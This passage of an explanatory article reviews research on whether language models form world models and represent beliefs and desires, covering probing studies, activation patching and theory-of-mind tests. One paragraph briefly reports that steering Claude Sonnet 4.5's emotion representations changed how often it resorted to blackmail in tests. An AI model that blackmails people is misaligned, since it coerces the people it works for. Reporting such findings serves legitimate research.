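Llama 2 does locate places more precisely, but its R² of 0.89 is lower than the score of about 0.96 from always guessing the average location of each place's country. Within countries, Llama 2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probe's training, the probe could not locate places on those continents from any of the representations.

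A probe can estimate a place's longitude by combining indirect clues in the embedding of its name. The names of places further east have embeddings closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west have embeddings closer to those of the names of American universities.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have no world model. His results also show how much geography ordinary word associations contain. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how such structure gets into text, using the months of the year as one example. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar, so "January" goes with "February" about as often as "November" goes with "December". Put formally,

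P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance from i to j)

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together, P(i) and P(j) are how common each is, and C depends only on the distance between them. Karkada and colleagues proved that word embeddings learned from such statistics arrange the months in a circle. If the months are numbered from 1 to 12, the main coordinates of month m are proportional to

cos(2πm / 12) and sin(2πm / 12)

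The activations of large language models also contain a circle of this kind. The researchers then deleted every sentence that names two months, and word embeddings trained on the remaining text still formed a circle. Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "January" and "February" both occur near words like "snow", so a model can learn that they are close in the year without ever seeing them in the same sentence.

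The same approach may extend to less familiar subjects. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that celestial objects lie on a sphere in a language model's activations, and relates this to symmetries in how their names occur together. The pattern appears in a field guide of 131,000 tokens and more clearly in a model with 123 billion parameters.

These studies undermine the contrast between learning word statistics and learning about the world. People write about snow in January because January is cold in much of the world, so the statistics contain some of the world's structure. However, a model whose activations encode that structure may still be unable to use it when something unexpected happens.

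### Good directions from a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" and "east". A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for nearly all new trips, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Anyone using it might assume that it had learned the street map.

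A model can choose legal moves accurately without representing the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions because the columns are almost never full. Detecting this failure requires looking further ahead than the next move.

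They therefore introduced two tests. In the compression test, two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. From there, the same turns are valid for both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. In the distinction test, the taxis are at different corners or have different destinations, and the network should identify which series of turns are valid for one taxi but not the other.

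| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current corner | Treats two routes to the same corner alike | Recognises turns that distinguish two situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | About 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | About 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The probe results show why it matters whether a model uses the information a probe finds. A probe could identify the taxi's location from the network's activations 91% of the time, but the network's predictions of where the taxi could go next still depended on the route it had taken to get there.

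The researchers also tried to draw the street map implied by the routes that the network trained on random routes produced. The map needed streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. When they added mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan's, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips.

This matters when a trip is disrupted. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as if a road were closed. With a 1% chance of this at each turn, the share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. For the network trained on random routes, 97% of trips were still valid when half of its turns were replaced. Its training data included taxis in many places heading in many directions, whereas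 shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn.

Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games did well on the compression and distinction tests, but one trained on championship games did badly on both. The most famous example of a world model may therefore be partly a result of unusually varied training data.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. After training on 10 million simulated solar systems, the network predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

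The inductive bias probe tests what a network learns easily. Researchers retrain the network on a few examples of a new quantity that depends only on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network already organises orbits by these properties, it should extend the examples to other orbits accordingly. When the researchers did this with 100 small sets of examples, the network often made similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

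They also retrained it to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers then searched for formulas that fitted the network's predictions in five samples of solar systems, and found a different one each time. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not even depend on distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

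Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were close together, and it never fully learned this. Its inaccurate representation of distance made it hard for the network to work out forces.

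Liu and colleagues used the coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, their network fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. When they let it use only the most recent positions, it represented the forces. Predicting a sequence can therefore teach a network the underlying law under the right conditions. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for, and nobody knows what conditions would lead a network to learn human motives.

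The 2025 study also used its test on Othello. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the real ones. This is compatible with the near-perfect results from probes, which were trained on around 100,000 examples. A network may encode the board in a form that a probe can find, yet not rely on it when learning something new. Training on next-move prediction only rewards a network for distinguishing boards that lead to different moves. Similarly, a model can predict a con man's letters without distinguishing him from an honest adviser.

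### Do large language models have coherent world models?

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the evidence on world models comes from games and other narrow domains. General language models might do better, because they learn from text far more varied than a list of taxi routes.

The few direct tests are not very encouraging, though the models tested are now old. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models logic puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a full answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. A version of Qwen 1.5 did best, at 53%.

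In 2025, the researchers who had studied orbits gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets in five simulated solar systems and ten values of the force in each, without saying that the values were forces. The models mostly did poorly at predicting the force at the other positions, although their training text must have explained Newton's law many times. The test was small, and the models may have known the law but failed to recognise that it applied.

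*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines whether models use the representations they have. The prompt contains a random walk around a hidden network of connected points, and a probe tests whether the model's activations contain the network's layout. The researchers then remove the layout from the activations and compare how much this harms performance with the effect of removing an unrelated part of the same size. They find that worked examples in the prompt get the models to use the layout. A model that fails a single question may therefore have a suitable representation that the question didn't prompt it to use.

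In 2026, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, predict which emotion a character in a story feels, even when the story never names it. Barenholtz tried averaged word embeddings on similar stories, and they picked the right one of 12 emotions 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains plenty of words associated with despair. But Sofroniew and colleagues also found that intervening on the representations changed Claude's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail in tests. Word embeddings cannot explain that result, so it is much better evidence than decoding that the model uses what it represents.

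### What this means for grounding

The Othello network received 60 arbitrary symbols and learned to represent the board they referred to. This is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained on symbols alone can learn only which symbols tend to follow others. It also gives some support to Piantadosi and Hill's argument that we can only tell whether a model has concepts by examining how its internal states relate to each other.

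Defenders of the octopus argument could reply that Othello is a special case. A list of moves determines the whole board, whereas a conversation leaves out most of the situation it is about. The evidence from months and places partly answers this, since it comes from models trained on ordinary text. But it is weaker evidence of a world model, because much of it shows only that the information is present in the model.

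None of these experiments settles whether a model's symbols refer to anything. If people somewhere played Othello with cards instead of discs, a network trained on their moves would learn the same representation, which is the same problem as with Putnam's imaginary water. A probe can't settle the question either, because the researcher supplies the labels that connect the activations to discs or degrees of longitude. If a model's words do refer, something else must connect them to the world, such as their history in a community of speakers.

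For the programmer, it matters more whether the agent's representation of her project is complete enough and whether the agent uses it. A coding agent might navigate her files as well as the taxi network navigated Manhattan, then make serious mistakes the first time she moves a folder. It can avoid some of these mistakes by listing the files again, a kind of check the taxi network didn't have. But it can't look up what she wants in the same way unless she has written it down.

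## Do models represent who believes what and who wants what?

An Othello board is in only one position at a time, so a network can track it with a single record. But the characters in a story may each have different beliefs about what is going on. To predict where Maxi will look for the chocolate, a model has to track both which cupboard he thinks it is in and which one it is actually in. A coding agent has to do the same for a programmer who thinks her software works when it doesn't. Researchers know much more about how models represent beliefs than about how they represent desires.

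### Noor and the oat milk

In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and ran the text through Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

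| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

A probe that could detect only whether the statement was true, or only whether Noor saw the swap, would be right about her belief half the time. A linear probe can do better only if the model has already combined the two pieces of information in its activations.

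Zhu and colleagues probed the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but probes on a small group in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

To test whether this information affected the model's answers, they shifted its activations in the direction that the probe associated with a character believing something false, and asked it about new stories. Without the shift, Mistral answered 95% of questions correctly when the character's belief was true but only 33% when it was false. With it, Mistral answered 85% and 66% correctly, and the share of stories in which it got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. Shifting the activations in random directions had almost no effect. Mistral apparently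 had some information about what the character had seen, but usually answered according to the facts anyway.

The intervention worked less well in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but accuracy on true beliefs fell from 73% to 63%, and the share of cases where the model got both versions right barely changed, from 37% to 38%. The model treated characters as mistaken more often but was not much better at telling when they were. The "think vector" in OLMo 2 had a similar effect.

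*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama 2 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Probes detected characters' beliefs more accurately in larger models and in post-trained ones. In a control task with shuffled labels, the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Probes could detect the true state of the scene from the first layers, but the character's belief only from the middle ones. The true state may be easy to detect from a simple cue. In Noor's story, it is always the last milk mentioned.

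They also varied the prompt in four ways that left the character's belief unchanged:

- They added ten random tokens.
- They added a statement from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They stated what the character believed at the start.

The probes were sensitive to these changes. The random tokens and the unrelated statement might be expected to confuse a model, but the other changes should help it, and *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, notes that the probes were sensitive even to those. A person who knew what Noor believed would be unlikely to lose track of it when reminded what she had poured.

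### Bob, Carla and the drinks

A probe can detect a belief without revealing how the model worked it out. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the individual steps. In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct finds the answer as follows:

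1. It labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "beer", it brings together the labels for Bob, the bottle and the beer. At "coffee", it does the same for Carla, the cup and the coffee.
3. When it reaches the question, it carries the labels "second character" and "second object" to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer".
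4. From the colon, it looks back for a drink with matching character and object labels. It finds them at "coffee" and retrieves the label "second drink".
5. It looks back again for the drink with that label, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

If the question were what Carla believes the *bottle* contains, the labels would be "second character" and "first object". No drink has that combination, and the correct answer is "unknown".

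Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. The model performs it by attention. For each token, an attention head computes a query q and a key k, which are both lists of numbers. How much a later token t draws on an earlier token s is proportional to

exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The product q_t · k_s is large when the query and the key match. The labels at the colon work like a call number that a reader brings to a library, and those at "coffee" work like the number on a book's spine. Once they match, the head copies other information stored at that token. This is an efficient arrangement for a model that reads the story before the question, because it can file everything without knowing what it will need.

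### Swapping activations between stories

To test this account, the researchers used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with something else. The correct answer to the same question is now "tea". They copied the activations at the final colon from this story into the original one, whose correct answer is "coffee".

| Layers where they made the copy | New answer to the original story | What the copy apparently carried |
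|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | The label "first drink" |
| After 56 | Tea | The word "tea" |

The answer "beer" is the most informative result because it is wrong for both stories. Tea is the first drink in the second story and beer is the first drink in the original, so the copied activations carried the label "first drink". If the model had already retrieved the word itself, it would have answered "tea", as it did when the researchers copied activations in later layers.

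Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the answer changed to "tea" in all 80. Another experiment changed the labels at the names and objects in layers 20 to 34. The model then named the other drink, but only if the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the labels at the drinks changed along with those at the question, so they still matched and the answer stayed the same. This pattern would be hard to explain without something like the proposed labels.

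The model uses another lookback when one character can see the other. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know that the cup contains coffee. The model appears to create a visibility label at this added sentence and use it at later tokens to retrieve information about Carla. When the researchers copied activations from a story in which one character could see the other into one in which he could not, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

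Copying the activations at the visibility sentence alone worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question and answer alone worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, Prakash and colleagues had to copy the activations at both places, as expected if the labels there must match. What the model retrieves is less clear. They speculate that it is Carla's order label, which would let the model look up her drink when answering about Bob.

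### How far does the result extend?

Prakash and colleagues tested 15 models and studied only the three that scored above 80% both with and without sentences about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 52% without those sentences and 36% with them. Even with the three chosen models, the experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, so they explain how a model succeeds but not what goes wrong when it fails.

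The prompt also made the task easier. It included the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe, with an instruction to answer "unknown" otherwise, so the model did not have to infer the link between seeing and believing on its own.

Also, nobody in these stories is mistaken. Bob either knows what is in the cup or he doesn't, so a model could do well by tracking who handled or watched what, without representing a belief that conflicts with the facts. But Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also operates in the story collection that includes Noor's, where characters can be wrong.

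### How models separate belief from fact

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies false beliefs directly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It gives a model a pair of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then has the model complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The paper attributes the separation between belief and reality to routing over a shared value slot, rather than to storing Anna's colour and the real colour in different kinds of places.

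A small part of the model's activations controlled which colour it named, whether the question was about Anna's belief or the facts. The researchers identified this part using one kind of question, then used it to change answers to the other kind, where it had 87 to 95% as much effect. They call it a value slot because it holds a colour but does not determine whether that colour is what Anna believes or what is true.

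A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determined whether the model answered with the real colour or the one Anna believed. The researchers took this part from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, and inserted it into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. In every case, the model switched to the colour Anna believed, not the colour from the other sentence. When they removed this part from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

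The model can also fill the slot with a belief it has to infer. In another set of stories, Anna paints a cup blue and Ben paints it red, but Carol sees only Anna. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief 99% of the time. The stories did not include a rule connecting seeing with believing, so the model must have learned that connection in training.

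A probe alone would have been misleading here. At the colour word, a probe could detect with 100% accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality, but that information was not part of the slot that controlled the answer.

### Belief or bookkeeping?

A restaurant's till can record that Bob ordered a beer and Carla a coffee, and retrieve either order by name, but we wouldn't say it represents what Bob believes. Llama's labels and lookbacks do something similar. The mechanism Steele and colleagues found also isn't specific to beliefs. Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends it to counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts.

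This generality does not settle whether models represent beliefs, since a person might also use ordinary memory to keep track of what her friends think. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting a representation as one of belief. The criteria concern a model's own beliefs, but they can be adapted to beliefs it attributes to others.

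| Criterion | For the model's own beliefs | For Noor's belief about the milk |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | It matches what Noor would believe, given what she saw |
| Coherence | Beliefs fit together and do not depend on wording | If she thinks the pitcher contains only oat milk, she does not also think it contains almond milk |
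| Uniformity | The same method of reading beliefs works across subjects | It also works for beliefs about money or neighbours |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief | The model uses it to predict what Noor will say and do |

A representation can meet each criterion more or less fully. Accuracy alone is not enough, as Herrmann and Levinstein found when they examined a probe that seemed to detect whether a model believed simple facts. Its accuracy was above 80% until they added sentences containing "not", then fell to between 40 and 60%. The probe had presumably detected something that was only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

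Models that do well on these simple stories largely meet the accuracy criterion. Coherence is weaker, because small changes to the prompt affected the representations that Bortoletto and colleagues examined. Rivière and colleagues found a similar weakness in OLMo 2, whose answers depended on what David knew even when the question was about Marta.

There is some evidence that the model handles different beliefs in the same way. The part that selects Anna's belief works after "reckons" and "is convinced" as well as "believes", and Steele and colleagues found the same kind of slot when they replaced colours with materials. But their sentences came from a few templates and described simple beliefs, such as the colour of a cup, whereas people's beliefs are usually more complex.

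Changing these representations changes a model's answers to questions about beliefs, which is good evidence that the model uses them to answer such questions. However, people attribute beliefs mainly to explain and predict actions. For example, if Noor wants to serve oat milk and thinks it is in the pitcher, we can predict that she will pour from the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues tested predictions of this kind, which Steele and colleagues did not. When they changed Mistral's representations along the direction they had identified from questions about beliefs, its accuracy in predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

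A model can identify a character's false belief and still fail to predict how the character will act on it. Zhu and colleagues list results for older chatbots in which GPT-3.5 identified 69% of false beliefs but correctly predicted only 19% of mistaken characters' actions. It mostly predicted that the characters would act on facts they did not know. GPT-4 scored 98% and 81%, a much smaller gap.

Researchers have applied these standards more thoroughly to models' own beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four criteria and found that large models did well on accuracy and use but only moderately on coherence. Anthropic has implanted facts in models and tested whether the models apply those facts in related contexts and maintain them under pressure. A comparable test for Noor would be whether the model expects her to tell a customer with an almond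 allergy that the cappuccino is safe. Passing it would take more than a record that pairs Noor with oat milk.

### Disabling the units that respond to minds

If models reason about minds with some of the same mechanisms they use to understand speakers, models that are better at one should tend to be better at the other. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this in 48 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets that tested pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models' average scores on the two kinds of test had a correlation of 0.68. General ability could explain part of this, although theory of mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on grammar and entailment tests did.

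The researchers then searched 20 of these models for the units involved, where a unit is a single number in the activations. They compared each unit's response to stories about mental states with its response to similar stories that did not require thinking about anybody's mind. In one story about mental states, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, so he has a false belief about where they are. In one of the comparison stories, a printed bus schedule is out of date, so the information is also outdated but nobody has a false belief.

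They selected the units whose responses differed most, up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. For comparison, they disabled the same number of units whose responses differed least. Disabling the mental-state units lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics. A drop of 0.25 would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 65%.

Most of this damage was not specific to those units. Theory-of-mind scores fell only 0.06 more than in the comparison, and pragmatics scores only 0.07 more. Both differences were statistically reliable, but they imply that disabling the comparison units did roughly three quarters as much harm. General language scores did not reliably fall, but the researchers could not establish that pragmatics scores fell more than general language scores did.

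The mental-state units also seem to support tasks that have little to do with minds. In the models that the researchers examined further, disabling these units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to keep track of changes to things described in a text. This fits the account of Bob and Carla, in which the model has to track who put what where before it can work out who knows about it. The experiment may therefore have disrupted entity tracking more than any separate ability to reason about beliefs.

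### Desires and intentions

A coding agent needs to know what the programmer wants at least as much as what she believes, but there is much less evidence that models represent desires. Many of the stories used to study beliefs state what the character wants, such as Noor's desire to make a cappuccino, so the model does not have to infer it. Zhu and colleagues found that words about the character's desire influenced the activations associated with her belief. This suggests that the model uses those words, but not that it represents what she wants separately.

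The experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues come closer to testing desires, but they test desires and beliefs together. In one story, a football coach plans to practise outdoors unless there is lightning, and the storm never comes. The model has to say whether he wanted to practise indoors or outdoors. The researchers selected a single set of units using both stories like this and stories about false beliefs, so the harm from disabling those units cannot be attributed to desires in particular.

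Another set is about economic games. In one story, Nora intends to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and he angrily rejects it. Tsvilodub and colleagues count this set as relevant to desires and emotions, but the question is whether Ben believes Nora is trying to cheat him.

They also used two sets of stories about intentions, one about moral responsibility and the other about what speakers mean. Disabling the units selected with these stories did not reliably do more harm than disabling the comparison units. This is only weak evidence that models lack representations of intentions, since the method may have picked the wrong units. The stories about speakers required the model to classify a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless, and the selected units were mostly in the last layers, so these units may have had more to do with choosing one of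 those four words than with working out the speaker's intention.

Some related results are more encouraging. The network that Andreas trained on an artificial encyclopedia represented which kind of author was writing, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents characters' emotions even when a story doesn't name them. A character who is disappointed by an outcome probably wanted something else. But many wishes could lead to the same disappointment, so a model could represent the emotion without representing the goal.

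Desires are also harder to study than beliefs. Changing "sees" to "does not see" changes what Noor believes and leaves almost everything else in the story alone. A change that small can rarely alter what she wants without stating the desire outright. If the researcher changes the events instead, a probe may detect the new topic rather than the new goal.

Steele and colleagues distinguish between stated and inferred beliefs, and the same distinction applies to wishes. If a story states that Anna wants the cup to be blue, a model could repeat her wish by looking it up, much as it looks up Carla's coffee. An assistant also needs to infer unstated wishes. The programmer typed only that she wanted the tests to pass, but she also wanted them to remain in the project.

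Woodward's experiment with infants suggests how to test whether a model infers a person's goal. Suppose Carla stops at a market stall every morning and takes a pear from the box on the right, never an apple from the box on the left. Today the stallholder has swapped the two boxes. A model that represents her as wanting a pear should predict that she will go left, whereas one that only tracks where she usually goes should predict right.

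Researchers could then copy activations from a story in which she always takes an apple from the left. If the copied activations encode her goal, the model's prediction should change to the right, where the apples are now. If they encode only the side she usually chooses, the prediction should stay on the left.

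## Do models work out what people mean and want in use?

Copying activations from one story to another requires access to a model's parameters, which the companies that make the most capable models don't release. Most public evidence about how well these models understand people therefore comes from their behaviour. Researchers first tested models on stories written for children, then on games in which the model has to act on what it infers. The programmer's case is harder than either, because her request leaves out part of what she wants.

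### Passing the children's tests

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of learning language. In the version of the study published in 2024, he gave 11 models false belief tasks, some like the story about Maxi and others about containers with misleading labels. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote new stories, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either models had acquired theory of mind or the tests had never measured it in people.

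Other results soon supported the same conclusion. James Strachan and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. In a study published in 2026, Winnie Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 and adults on chains of mental states. For example, "Anna thinks that Ben wants Carol to believe the shop is shut" has three mental states. GPT-4 did better than adults on chains of six.

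### Small changes to the story

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5. In the story about the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", when Sam could not see inside, GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability that she believed the bag contained chocolate. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would look in the basket.

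The changes should have altered the answers, but GPT-3.5 mostly stuck to the old ones.

| Change | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it contains popcorn | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it contains chocolate | 87% |
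| The containers are a glass chest and a clear plastic box | John thinks the cat is still in the chest | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The last mistake resembles OLMo 2's error about Marta, who moved the wine herself. GPT-3.5 had apparently learned that in stories like these, people look in the wrong place.

The results also depended on how Ullman asked. When the story about the transparent bag ended with "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, the correct answer, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported the opposite result, which he traced to an accidental extra space in his prompt.

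Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but cannot multiply 213 by 261, it has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply.

### What was GPT-4 missing?

A model could fail on the transparent bag for reasons other than poor reasoning about minds. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step where the reasoning breaks down. In one of their stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers added one missing inference at a time to the text and measured how often GPT-4 answered correctly.

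| What the story says | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of these errors to models never having seen a transparent bag. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside did not help. It improved only when told that Anna looked and recognised the ice cream. Accuracy was just 27% when she instead recognised what the *label* said, so the longer text alone does not explain the improvement. GPT-3.5 improved less, to 54%, barely better than guessing.

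Once GPT-4 had that fact, it could usually work out from Anna's delight what she likes to eat. This is modest evidence that it could infer a desire as well as a belief. Its weakness was working out what Anna knew, and an assistant with the same weakness could misjudge what a user wants because it misjudged what the user knows.

### What do the tests measure?

In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) criticize this research more broadly, including tests like Ullman's own. They point out that saying a model has theory of mind can mean that it gives the same answers as a person, or that it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Studies that find theory of mind in models mostly rely on the first meaning, and studies that deny it mostly rely on the second, so both groups can be right.

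They compare the false belief task to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead passes if it touches its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test would still be useful for children.

Hu and colleagues also describe how a model can succeed or fail for irrelevant reasons. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and somebody moves it to the bedroom, a model may correctly predict that she will look in the kitchen because that is where forks usually are. Companies may also update a closed model after researchers publish its mistakes, so that it gets those questions right even if its general method is no better. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" and recommend testing models that anyone can download, since these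 stay the same.

Altered stories have problems too. They are longer and demand more knowledge, and Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on them, though not nearly as badly as models. Describing a scene in words can also mislead. Nobody watching Sam would think about whether she can smell the popcorn, but a reader who is told she can't may suspect that the label will matter.

Hu and colleagues want tests to focus on how a model reaches its answers. This matters to a user because she will keep giving her assistant requests that no tester has tried, and a method that works only on familiar stories will eventually get one wrong. She has no particular reason to care whether the assistant reasons as she does, as long as it gets her wishes right.

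### Stories nobody has told before

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by generating stories at random. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates stories by moving characters between rooms and tracking who saw whom. GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on a classic false belief story with five events. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Twelve students averaged 96% on stories from the program.

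The researchers have since added newer models, including GPT-5.4. In stories with 100 events, they asked where one character thinks a second character thinks a third one is. GPT-5.4 did only 9 percentage points better than GPT-4, which is three years older. All the models did much better when the question required the same information but didn't mention thoughts, such as where the third character went when the other two were in the room with her. So the models could often find the relevant event but not work out that the question about thoughts depended on it.

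These stories are tedious, and some mistakes have little to do with other minds. R1 often ran out of space while restating the story in its reasoning, and GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information. Models did worst on the program's tasks about characters' goals, which are more relevant to intentions.

### Ask, tell or pass

Answering a question about a character's belief is easier than using that belief to decide what to do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models and 10 people in a game with a teammate and two opponents. A player sees objects go into containers only while that player is in the room. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before that, the model can ask another player what is in a container or tell another player,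 either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing.

Suppose the teammate saw an orange go into the bag and left, and then somebody swapped it for a banana. If the teammate has to answer, the model should tell her about the banana. If nobody touched the orange, the model should pass and save the half point.

When models had to act without writing out any reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some newer ones matched people at judging what the teammate knew. Ackerman then took seven of the better models and compared their actions with their answers to direct questions about the same scenes, and with their actions when the prompt listed what each player knew.

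| What the model had to work out | Correct action | Correct answer to a direct question | Correct action with a list of who knows what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows what is in the container | 89% | 95% | 98% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64% | 99.7% | 97% |
| Whether the model itself may have missed something | 53% | 62% | 92% |

Six of the seven models were asked the direct questions. The question in the second row was what the teammate believes when her belief is false. The models nearly always answered it correctly, but they often told her something she already knew. They could act sensibly once the prompt stated who knew what. They apparently had trouble working out people's beliefs and applying them in a single step.

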